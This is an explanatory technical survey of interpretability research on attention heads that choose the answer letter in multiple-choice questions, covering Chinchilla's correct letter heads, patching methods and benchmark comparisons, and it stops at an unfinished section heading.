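# Attention heads that select the answer in multiple-choice questions

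## What a model must do to answer a multiple-choice question

An attention head is a small component of a language model that carries information from one place in a text to another. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, a few attention heads, most of them near the middle of the network, strongly affect which letter it prints. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes such heads in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a few similar heads in four families of open models, and finds that misleading text in the prompt changes the answer mainly through its effect on these heads.

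Both studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer the computation inside a neural network. Researchers in this field study multiple choice partly because so much model testing has relied on it. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), long a standard benchmark, has roughly 16,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. A model's score on such a test depends on both what it knows and how well it handles the format, and a model can be good at one but not the other.

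### The steps of the task

Take a short question with four options:

```
Corn is yellow. What colour is corn?
A. grey
B. pink
C. yellow
D. blue
Answer:
```

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a test set of questions in this style, where the prompt supplies the fact. The letters are the option labels, and the words after them are the option contents. To answer correctly, a model has to work out that the question asks for the colour of corn and choose the content "yellow". It then has to find the matching label, C, and print it instead of the word "yellow".

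People barely notice the step of finding the label for the answer they have chosen. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, showed that language models can fail at this step, and named the ability multiple choice symbol binding, or symbol binding for short. In their example, the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and GPT-3 gave the highest probability to A. When they reversed the order, so that A stood for French beans, GPT-3 still gave the highest probability to A.

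To measure this, they asked each question under every possible order of its options (24 orders for four options) and calculated the share of orders in which the model chose the content it chose most often overall. A model that always prints A scores 25 per cent, which is about what GPT-2 scored. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on code, scored far higher, as did the larger of two InstructGPT models. A model can also score low without failing at binding, if it is unsure of the content and tends to choose whichever option comes first.

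Lieberum and colleagues separated the steps differently. They scored Chinchilla models of three sizes on MMLU twice, once by the label the model preferred and once by the text of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68 per cent by label and 65 per cent by text. The 7-billion model got 26 per cent by label, which is about chance, and 32 per cent by text. The six-point gap is weak evidence that the smaller model knew answers it could not label, but a second test supports the claim better. The team asked which of four options matched a given random token, a question that requires no factual knowledge. Only the largest model did better than an even guess among A, B, C and D, so the smaller models had learned to answer with a letter but could not tell which letter was correct.

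Small size alone probably doesn't prevent a model from answering by letter. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that small models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters answers by letter well above chance. Wiegreffe and colleagues also followed Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through its training. Its accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to nearly perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. All the models they tested gave the right colour every time when asked for the word instead of the letter, so errors on the letter version come from the format.

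These steps describe the task, and a model need not carry them out one after another. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) further divides the choice of content into evaluating each option and picking a winner, and treats binding as an extra step that the format adds. Experiments are needed to find where in the network each part happens.

### From tokens to a letter

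A language model reads its prompt as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector through a stack of $L$ layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each layer contains $H$ attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons). At position $i$, layer $\ell$ makes this update:

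$$r_i^{(\ell)} = r_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r_i^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $o_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of head $h$, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP. An MLP works on one position at a time. Only attention heads move information between positions, so information about the word "yellow" in option C must pass through at least one head to affect the printed letter.

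The model predicts the answer from the final token of the prompt, at position $T$. It multiplies $r_T^{(L)}$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because $r_T^{(L)}$ is a sum, each logit is also a sum, to which every head and every MLP adds its own term (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Real models also normalise the vectors by rescaling them, but these analyses usually omit that step or hold it fixed.

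Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its number within the layer, so L17H24 is head 24 of layer 17. These numbers are meaningful only within one model. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads (5,120 in all), while Olmo 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads (1,024). Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, allows a rough comparison. Layer 24 matters in both models, but its relative depth is 0.30 in Chinchilla and 0.75 in Olmo, where Wiegreffe and colleagues still count it as a middle layer. A workable definition of "middle layers" is therefore a relative depth between about 0.3 and 0.8. Small differences within this wide range matter little, because counting layers from 0 instead of 1 shifts relative depth by 0.03 in a 32-layer model.

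### Inside one attention head

A head at position $i$ computes a query vector from the residual stream there and a key vector from the residual stream at every position $j$ that it can read. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head pays to that position:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{(W_Q r_i)^\top (W_K r_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{i,n}}}$$

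The model learns the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in training, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The attention weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ are positive and add up to 1. The head then reads a value vector from each position through a third matrix, $W_V$, mixes the values in proportion to the weights, and writes the result back through a fourth, $W_O$:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, W_O W_V\, r_j$$

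Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act in two pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which controls where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which controls what the head writes once it attends somewhere. One can study the pairs separately, for instance by recording the attention weights in one run and holding them fixed in another. The head's output is then a linear function of the vectors it reads. Elhage and colleagues worked with toy models of at most two layers and no MLPs. The algebra also applies to large models, but researchers had to test the findings about particular heads again in those models.

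A head's QK and OV circuits do not change from one prompt to the next. If a head behaves differently on two prompts, the difference must come from its input vectors, which earlier heads and MLPs help to write. An earlier head can change where a later head attends by altering its query or keys (Q-composition and K-composition), or change the content that the later head passes on (V-composition).

A toy example shows what both circuits do. Suppose that a head at the final token has the scores below at the four options' positions and negligible scores elsewhere. Suppose also that its OV circuit copies, so that if the head put all its attention on one option, it would add 5 to the logit of that option's letter and nothing to the others.

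| Option | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight | Added to that letter's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| C | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The exponentials add up to about 24.8, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The head then writes the vector (0.20, 0.55, 4.05, 0.20) along the four letter directions. If nothing else affected the logits, C would receive about 93 per cent of the probability among the four letters. If we swap the scores of B and C, the head writes 4.05 towards B and the answer changes to B, even though the OV circuit is unchanged.

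The attention weights alone do not show whether the head makes C more or less likely. If the OV circuit had written with the opposite sign, the same attention weight of 0.81 on option C would have made C less likely. The correct letter heads that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla and the decision heads that Sun and colleagues found in other models both resemble the copying version of this toy head.

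### What each position can know

Both sums in the formulas run only over positions up to $i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, means that the vector at each position can contain information only from that token and earlier ones.

In the corn question, the label C comes before the word "yellow", so the vector at the label can encode the letter and its place in the list but not the content that follows. The word "yellow" comes after both the question and the label, so its vector can combine information from all three. The final token comes after the question and all the options. A model could in principle carry each label forward to the position of its content, where an attention head could read the letter. Or it could first select an option's content, put that result into the query at the final token, and look up the matching label.

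The mask also allows a third route, because a label can carry information about the options before it. Lieberum and colleagues sketch how a head might use this. The head gives no attention to a label if the correct content has already appeared, and otherwise gives it a score that rises with the number of wrong options so far. With "yellow" in third place, A scores 0, B scores 1, C scores 2 and D gets no attention, so the head attends most to C even if its query carries no information about the answer. Wong and colleagues point out that a running record of the best option so far can only be stored after that option. A head can therefore attend to the right label without having received the answer from the final token.

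### Why researchers use single letters

Before lettered options became common, evaluators mostly used what Robinson and colleagues call cloze prompting. The evaluator gives the model the question without the options and measures how probable each answer text is as a continuation. This takes at least one pass through the model per option, and a correct answer scores badly if its wording is rare or awkward. With lettered options, the evaluator needs only one pass and compares four logits at one position.

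This makes mechanisms easier to study, because a researcher can move "yellow" from C to A, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and get two runs that should differ in the printed letter. Activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another, relies on such pairs. Researchers still have to be careful with tokens. Lieberum and colleagues ended their prompts with an opening bracket after "Answer:" so that Chinchilla would put its probability on the bare letter instead of spreading it over near-identical tokens.

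Multiple-choice questions are convenient to study, but they limit what experiments can show. Comparing the four letters with one another misses any component that raises all four equally, so it doesn't show how the model recognises that it should answer with a letter. The colour questions state the relevant fact in the prompt, so they reveal little about how a model retrieves knowledge. Wong and colleagues cite earlier findings that the most probable first token often disagrees with the answer a model writes out in full. They also object to intervening mainly at the final token, because a model that has already chosen an option by then would have done so at positions those experiments don't change.

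## How interventions locate the heads that matter

A large model has thousands of attention heads. To find the few that affect its choice among A, B, C and D, researchers can calculate how much each head directly adds to the four letters' scores in a single run, or change a head's output and measure how the answer changes. The two methods can rank heads differently because some heads affect the answer mainly through later heads, and later components can undo an earlier head's effect.

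### What a head adds to each letter

Multiplying one head's output at the final token by the unembedding matrix gives that head's share of each logit. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. For a component with output $f(p)$ on prompt $p$, Lieberum and colleagues compute

$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U^{ABCD} f(p), \qquad \Delta_{\text{net}}(p) = \Delta(p) - \operatorname{mean}_{ABCD}\,\Delta(p)$$

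Here $W_U^{ABCD}$ is the part of the unembedding matrix for the four letters. Chinchilla's last normalisation step divides by $\mathrm{RMS}_p$, the root mean square of the final residual stream.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of A, 0.5 to B, 0.3 to C and 0.2 to D. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so only the differences affect the choice. Subtracting the mean of these four contributions, 0.75, leaves +1.25 for A, −0.25 for B, −0.45 for C and −0.55 for D. If A is the correct answer, the head's net direct effect on it is +1.25. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would also give high scores to heads that raise the logits of all four letters together.

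The method takes little compute, since one run per prompt gives the direct effect of every component. Lieberum and colleagues averaged these effects over 128 prompts to select 45 components of Chinchilla for closer study. But a head's direct effect leaves out everything that later components do with its output. Measuring the total effect, which includes this, requires an intervention.

In Chinchilla, direct and total effects agreed only loosely. L24H18 had a large total effect, mostly through later heads that use its output in their queries. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The team had no satisfying explanation for this, but suggested that later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong. They also noted that the direct calculation holds the RMS fixed, which could account for some of the difference.

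### Swapping one activation between two runs

Activation patching measures the total effect. It needs two prompts on which the model behaves differently. Sun and colleagues paired each persuasive prompt with a clean one that had a neutral sentence in place of the misleading passage and kept the same question, labels and option order. They ran the model on both prompts and stored each component's output. They then ran the persuasive prompt again, replaced one component's output with its stored clean value, and let everything after it compute as usual. The average rise in the probability of the correct option is the component's restoration score:

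$$R(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(P_i^{\text{patched}} - P_i^{\text{persuaded}}\right)$$

Here $P_i^{\text{persuaded}}$ is the correct option's probability on the $i$-th of $n$ persuasive prompts, and $P_i^{\text{patched}}$ is its probability on the same prompt after the patch to component $c$.

If the correct option has a probability of 0.10 in the altered run, 0.85 in the clean run and 0.60 after the patch, the restoration score is 0.50. One can also divide this by the gap between the two runs:

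$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{altered}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.10}{0.85 - 0.10} \approx 67\%$$

The share makes it easier to compare models with different starting gaps. It is unreliable when the gap is small, because a change of 0.01 is half of a gap of 0.02.

Lieberum and colleagues used more loosely matched pairs of multiple-choice prompts, with different correct answers. They copied a component's output from one prompt into the other and measured the change in the logit of the letter that was correct in the source prompt. Their patch pushed a model that was already answering correctly towards a different answer, whereas Sun and colleagues corrected a wrong answer.

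Several variants replace less than a head's whole output. Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves everything else alone. The input to a later component $B$ is a sum, so a researcher can subtract the output that head $A$ had in the current run and add the output it had in the other run:

$$x_B \leftarrow x_B - A(p_{\text{original}}) + A(p_{\text{intervention}})$$

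This shows which later components a head works through. If $B$ is the final step that produces the logits, the result is the head's direct effect.

Attention-pattern patching replaces only the attention weights. The head attends where it did in the clean run but still reads the vectors of the altered run:

$$\tilde{o}_T = \sum_{j \le T} \alpha_{T,j}^{\text{clean}}\, W_O W_V\, r_j^{\text{altered}}$$

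If restoring a head's original attention weights brings the correct answer back, the change in where the head attends was enough to cause the error. Swapping the value vectors while keeping the altered attention weights tests whether the content was responsible. When the prompts differ in length, the researcher also has to match up their positions.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to test whether the model depends on it. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which may put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. In the last layers, it can also change the RMS substantially and so rescale every other contribution. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over many prompts, which keeps any signal common to those prompts, such as one to answer with a letter. Resampling ablation inserts the component's output from another prompt, so the component takes a value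 it really produces on some input. This is the same operation as an activation patch that disrupts a correct answer.

### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Exact patching takes one additional run per component. For Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, that is 5,200 runs for each pair of prompts, and more if the researcher patches each position separately. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with a small change in each activation. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give the estimate in this form, where $h$ is a component's output and $m$ is the quantity of interest, such as a difference between two logits:

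$$s_h = \big(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{altered}}\big) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

Computing the formula takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass. Its weakness is that it treats the model's output as a linear function of the head's output. Suppose that the probability of C is a logistic (S-shaped) function of a head's output, which is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the altered run. Swapping the output lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.002. But the curve is almost flat at the clean value, with a slope of about 0.0025. Multiplying this slope by the distance of 12 gives an estimated drop of only 0.03, so a head with almost complete control over the answer would look unimportant.

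Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two runs. With five evenly spaced points, the estimate in the toy case rises to 0.98. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also used five steps when they tested this method against others in *MIB*. A gradient estimate is best used to choose candidates, which the researcher can then patch exactly.

### Redundant heads and self-repair

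All these methods usually score one head at a time, which can hide heads that do the same job. If two heads affect whether a model answers C, either one might be enough to produce that answer, or the model might need both.

| Intervention | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt one head in the clean run | C remains | C is lost |
| Disrupt both heads in the clean run | C is lost | C is lost |
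| Restore one head in the altered run | C returns | No change |
| Restore both heads in the altered run | C returns | C returns |

Disruption (noising) tests whether the model needs a head's normal output, and restoration (denoising) tests whether that output is sufficient to bring the answer back. If either of two heads is sufficient on its own, disrupting one at a time would miss both. If the model needs both heads, restoring one at a time would miss both. A restoration score cannot show that the model would fail without the head. Scores for individual heads also don't have to add up to 100 per cent, since two heads that are each sufficient would each recover 100 per cent of the gap between the disrupted and normal results.

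Self-repair is another difficulty, because later components can change what they do in response to the patch. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) examined a known case in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model has to continue with "Mary". One group of heads normally copies the name, and a group of backup heads takes over when researchers disable the first. Measured by ordinary disruption, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the primary heads 0.14, so ranking heads by this measure would put the two groups in the wrong order.

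One remedy is to hold some later components at their pre-patch values so that they can't compensate for the patch. The primary heads then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Since nobody knows in advance which components to hold, the method averages over many random selections. Path patching to the logits also avoids the problem, because the change doesn't reach any later component. Later heads may therefore be able to replace a head that has a large direct effect and a small total effect, although the same pattern would appear if later layers merely weakened strong logits. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour had distorted some of their results for individual letters.

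Patching heads in groups catches some of these cases. Lieberum and colleagues checked their 45 components by patching them all together. Nobody can test every group, since even 32 heads form about 4.3 billion subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a program, JuntaLearner, that begins with large sets of heads and gradually moves to smaller ones, favouring the sets whose disruption does the most damage.

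Their results suggest that single-head patching is less misleading on average than the GPT-2 case implies. Across five tasks and three models, they scored each ranking by how much damage removing its top heads did, with a maximum score of 1. Exact single-head patching scored 0.64 and JuntaLearner 0.65, or 0.67 with settings chosen separately for each task. Holding later components fixed lowered all three of their measures on GPT-2 and Llama. Ignoring the sign of the effect made a much larger difference. When they ranked heads by absolute effect size, so that harmful heads counted as highly as helpful ones, single-head patching fell to 0.56. None of the five tasks was multiple choice, so it remains uncertain how misleading single-head patching is for multiple-choice questions.

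A large drop in performance after removing a head also doesn't prove that the head is specific to the task, because the model may use it for many things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtracted the average damage that removing the same heads did to other tasks from the damage to the target task. Several rankings that did well on damage alone then scored below zero on some tasks. Researchers need a similar control before they call a head an answer-selection head in the narrow sense, even if removing it lowers accuracy on lettered questions.

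### Choosing the measure, the prompts and the examples

Measuring a head's effect in probabilities rather than logits can change which heads look important. Suppose that the correct letter has a single rival and that a head adds 2 to the correct letter's lead in logits. If the lead rises from −4 to −2, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12, a restoration score of 0.10. If the lead rises from −1 to +1, the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73, a score of 0.46 for the same logit contribution. Two such heads that start from −4 would each score 0.10 alone but 0.48 together, even though their logit contributions add up. If the probability is taken over the whole vocabulary, it also rises when a head makes all four letters more likely.

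Mueller and colleagues preferred the logit difference, following earlier experimental work, but noted that no measure is perfect. The logit difference registers partial effects that are too small to change the answer. But it has no upper limit, so a patch can raise it far beyond its value in the clean run, and a few extreme examples can dominate the average. Sun and colleagues used probabilities, so their scores differ between models partly because some models were more confident than others at the start.

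Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. A head that recognises the multiple-choice format does the same thing on both, so it scores zero however much the model depends on it. Patching also can't separate two properties that change together. Suppose the correct answer is third among options labelled A to D. If the second prompt only moves that answer to first place, its letter also changes from C to A, so the patch can't distinguish a vector that carries "first option" from one that carries "the letter A".

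The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues separates the position from the letter by including second prompts that change both the position of the correct answer and the labels. For example, a second prompt might label its options P, Q, R and S and put the correct answer first. If the copied vector carries the position, the model should answer A, the first label in the original prompt. If it carries the letter, the model should answer P.

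Sun and colleagues kept only questions that all four of their models answered correctly on the clean prompt, and then only those on which the misleading text moved the model to the intended wrong answer. This makes sense for a study of how persuasion succeeds, but it means the restoration score describes only successful persuasion. If the text changes 20 answers out of 100 and a head has a score of 0.50 on those 20 and zero on the rest, its average over all 100 questions is 0.10. Lieberum and colleagues also limited their study to six subjects that Chinchilla handled well. Both sets of examples are of little use for studying how a model selects a wrong answer on its own.

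### Why an attention map is not enough

An attention map shows a head's attention weights, which aren't enough to establish that the head selects a particular option. A head that attends strongly to option C can raise or lower C's logit, depending on the head's OV circuit, and a later head can cancel its output. The vector at option C may also contain information that earlier layers moved there from elsewhere in the prompt. And because the weights must add up to 1, a head has to attend somewhere even when no position contains useful information.

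Attention maps are more useful once an intervention has shown that a head matters. Lieberum and colleagues first found components by their effect on the logits, then used attention maps to sort them. Patching the attention pattern then tests whether the attention itself causes the result.

### Testing the methods on a benchmark

Most studies test their methods on their own prompts and by their own standards. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on the same tasks, including the colour questions from Wiegreffe and colleagues and a set of school science questions, both with four options. GPT-2 got only 6 per cent of the colour questions right, so the multiple-choice comparison uses small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

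The main test concerns circuits, meaning sets of components and connections that together perform a task. A method ranks the parts of the model by importance. The evaluator keeps the highest-ranked parts, gives all the others the values they would have on a second prompt, and checks how much of the original behaviour remains. With $m$ as the logit difference, $C$ as the circuit, $N$ as the full model and $\varnothing$ as the model with everything replaced, faithfulness is

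$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

This has the same form as the share of the gap recovered. The evaluator repeats the test at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it, and summarises the curve in two ways, with $k$ as the proportion of the model that the circuit includes:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

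The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, and zero is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0 over half the range of circuit sizes and 2 over the other half would have a CPR of 1, the same as a perfect copy of the model, but its CMD would be 1 instead of 0.

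On the colour questions, Mueller and colleagues reported these CMD scores:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Attribution patching, whole heads and MLPs | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attribution patching, single connections | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| The same with integrated gradients on the inputs | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
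| Exact patching, single connections | 0.36 | not run | not run |

Information flow routes, which compare the vectors that components read and write without intervening on them, did only moderately better than chance. Integrated gradients did best on average across all the tasks. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggested that they had run it on too few examples, and that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together.

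Circuits built from whole heads and MLPs also did worse than circuits built from single connections, probably because including a head means including all its outgoing connections, so the circuit can't be as small. This limits how precise any explanation in terms of whole heads can be, but it doesn't show that the heads were wrongly identified.

The benchmark also tested whether researchers could locate the answer's position and its letter separately in the residual stream. A method that learns directions from examples predicted the effect of swapping them in 91 to 100 per cent of cases at the best layer on the colour questions, and in 84 to 99 per cent on the easier science questions. The colour test had only about 100 training examples, and the experiment didn't identify the heads that write or read the information.

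Later work improved the scores but did not establish a best method. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported an open competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the scores of four methods gave the best results for Qwen on the colour questions, slightly improving CMD from 0.05 to 0.04 and CPR from 1.16 to 1.19. Another team found that the same connection could help on some examples and hurt on others, so it removed connections whose effect had an unstable sign. This worked well on several tasks but gave a CMD of 0.45 for Llama on the colour questions, much worse than plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues concluded that the best method depends on the metric.

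The 2026 results support that conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, a modified gradient method, had the best CMD on three Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. Arora and colleagues trained a ranking directly, rewarding it for preserving the model's behaviour at many circuit sizes. They report that it placed first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry.

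The same team pointed out that CPR has two flaws: faithfulness can rise far above 1, and large circuits get most of the weight, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the released circuits from *Matryoshka attribution* with their own and found that its advantage in CPR came mostly from exceeding the full model's logit difference. On CMD, converted so that higher is better and summed over 12 model-task combinations, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0. That comparison used whole heads and MLPs, while the leaderboard score of 5.6 was for single connections.

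Another result from Arora and colleagues is more encouraging for research on attention heads. When they compared rankings of whole components, the weaker gradient methods disagreed with their own mainly about MLPs and largely agreed about heads. Agreement on which heads matter does not show what those heads do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that benchmarks such as MIB score only how well methods locate circuits, and that explaining the components still relies mostly on human analysis.

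## Chinchilla: heads that copy the letter of the correct answer

Detailed research on answer-selection heads began in July 2023, when Lieberum and colleagues released their study of Chinchilla. Until then, researchers had mostly traced circuits in small models, such as two-layer toy models and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The team wanted to know whether the same methods would work on Chinchilla, which is about 600 times as large as that version of GPT-2. They also wanted to understand what information the important heads use, precisely enough to predict how the heads would behave on unfamiliar prompts.

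### A task that only the largest model could do

Multiple choice suited this purpose because only the largest of three Chinchilla models could do it. Lieberum and colleagues reported these accuracies on MMLU, with five solved examples in each prompt:

| Parameters | Scored by label | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

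The 1-billion-parameter model did little better than chance in either form. On the random-token questions, the two smaller models had an average loss of $\ln 4$ (about 1.39), which is the loss a model gets by giving each of the four letters a probability of 25 per cent.

To search for the heads, the team removed the solved examples and kept six subjects on which Chinchilla did well. Each prompt began with a line about a highly knowledgeable AI that answers questions on the subject, then gave the question and its four options. The team studied only how Chinchilla gets from the right content to the right letter, not how it retrieves the facts.

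### Forty-five components near the output

Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLPs (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) supply 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's logit. This percentage leaves out components that consistently lower that logit. For example, if the positive contributions came to 10 and the negative ones to −4, the 45 components would add 8, while the model's net total would be 6.

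Most of the MLPs among them specialise in one or two letters. They strongly promote those letters when they are correct, and have little effect or even do some harm when the answer is a different letter.

When the team replaced the outputs of all 45 components at once with their outputs from a second prompt, Chinchilla mostly gave the second prompt's answer. The patch recovered most of the accuracy and loss that Chinchilla has when run on the second prompt. This is good evidence that the answer passes through these components. It doesn't show that they compute the answer, because the patch would also succeed if they only passed on an answer computed in earlier layers. Lieberum and colleagues call what such a test finds a cross-section of the circuit.

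The total effects of individual components were much less orderly, varying widely across 1,024 prompts. L30H26, for example, had a median effect of zero but a substantial effect on some prompts. When B was the correct answer, almost all 45 components had a negative total effect on the correct letter, which the team couldn't explain. They decided not to use total effects to shorten the list of 45, so it may include some components whose contributions later layers cancel.

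Another Google DeepMind study from the same month, with several of the same researchers, suggests one reason why direct and total effects differ. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disrupted one layer at a time in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual sentences. When they disrupted an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most probable token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

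The same responses in the 70-billion-parameter model would explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They would also fit Lieberum and colleagues' suggestion that later layers weaken logits that are too strong. But McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall, intervened on whole layers, and used a model that can't answer by letter. Their result also doesn't explain why effects turn negative when B is correct.

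### Four kinds of attention pattern

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads by where they attend from the final token. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because a head that attends to a position with a near-zero value vector reads almost nothing there. Most heads fell into four groups:

| Group | Where the heads attend from the final token |
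|---|---|
| Correct letter heads | The label of the correct option |
| Uniform heads | All four labels, about equally |
| Single-letter heads | Mostly one fixed label, whichever option is correct |
| Amplification heads | The last few tokens of the prompt |

L40H62 is a correct letter head and has the largest direct effect of any head in the model. Its relative depth in the network is 0.50. When C is correct, it attends to the label C and raises the logit of C.

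The amplification heads come late in the network. Based on this and the heads' attention patterns, the team guessed that they strengthen information already present near the end of the prompt. The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. In their Alignment Forum summary, Lieberum and colleagues gave the example of a head that attends to B if B is correct, which behaves partly like a single-letter head and partly like a correct letter head.

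A single-letter head can't choose among the options by itself. A head that always attends to B reads a vector computed before the model reads B's content, so the vector can't encode whether B is right. D is a partial exception, since the vector at D could encode that none of the first three options was correct. Several single-letter heads might make a general choice as a group. Their outputs, and those of the uniform heads, probably vary somewhat with the answer. A head that wrote the same vector on every prompt would help some letters and hurt others by the same total amount, so its effect would average to zero over an even mix of answers.

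Chinchilla doesn't seem to get the letter from the option's content, because the heads with large direct effects attend almost entirely to labels. Only L24H18 and L28H23 attend much to other tokens, excluding the prompt's opening line and last few tokens. Some other mechanism must therefore determine which label a correct letter head attends to.

### How the answer reaches the correct letter heads

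The team used path patching on the queries of the correct letter heads to find the source, measuring how the heads' attention to the four labels changed. Six earlier heads had the strongest effects. L24H18 had the most consistent effect, which accounts for its large total effect on the answer.

L24H18, L19H51 and L26H20, which Lieberum and colleagues called content gatherers, attend from the final token to the last tokens of the correct option's content. In the earlier corn question, a content gatherer would attend to the end of "yellow" and copy information from there into the residual stream at the final token. L40H62, in a later layer, could then form a query that matches the label C. Sometimes the content gatherers split their attention between two options, perhaps because of the model's uncertainty about which was right. Sun and colleagues later judged their decision heads to be more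 like content gatherers than like correct letter heads.

The other three heads, L26H32, L32H26 and L35H56, attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt. The team speculated that these heads clean up or strengthen what the content gatherers have written.

A correct letter head also needs to read the right letter from the label it attends to. The team combined the head's OV circuit with the unembedding matrix to calculate how much the head would raise C relative to the other letters if it attended only to the label C. This potential effect grows steadily as the vector at the label passes through the layers. Most of the growth comes from many MLPs, mainly after layer 15, and hardly any comes from attention heads, except possibly those in the first layer. The MLPs contribute the same amount whichever option is correct, as one would expect if they only encode which letter the label is. Different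 MLPs matter for different correct letter heads, so these heads don't all read the letter from the same directions in the residual stream.

The evidence for the links in this route is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Each option's content gathers at its last token | Not studied |
| The question forms the content gatherers' queries | Conjecture |
| Content gatherers change the queries of correct letter heads | Tested by path patching |
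| MLPs at the labels supply the letter that the heads copy | Calculated from the heads' weights, without an intervention |
| The same MLPs form the keys at the labels | Not studied |
| Correct letter heads raise the correct logit | Direct effects calculated; patching the heads' attention supports the link |
| Amplification heads strengthen the result | Hypothesis from their position and attention |

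The conjecture about queries is that the final token holds a compressed form of the question, so a content gatherer only has to find the content that resembles it. If so, Chinchilla effectively selects an option when the content gatherers attend, around a quarter to a third of the way through the network. But the content gatherers could instead be passing on a judgement that earlier layers had already stored at the content, and these experiments can't distinguish the two possibilities.

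### What the queries and keys encode

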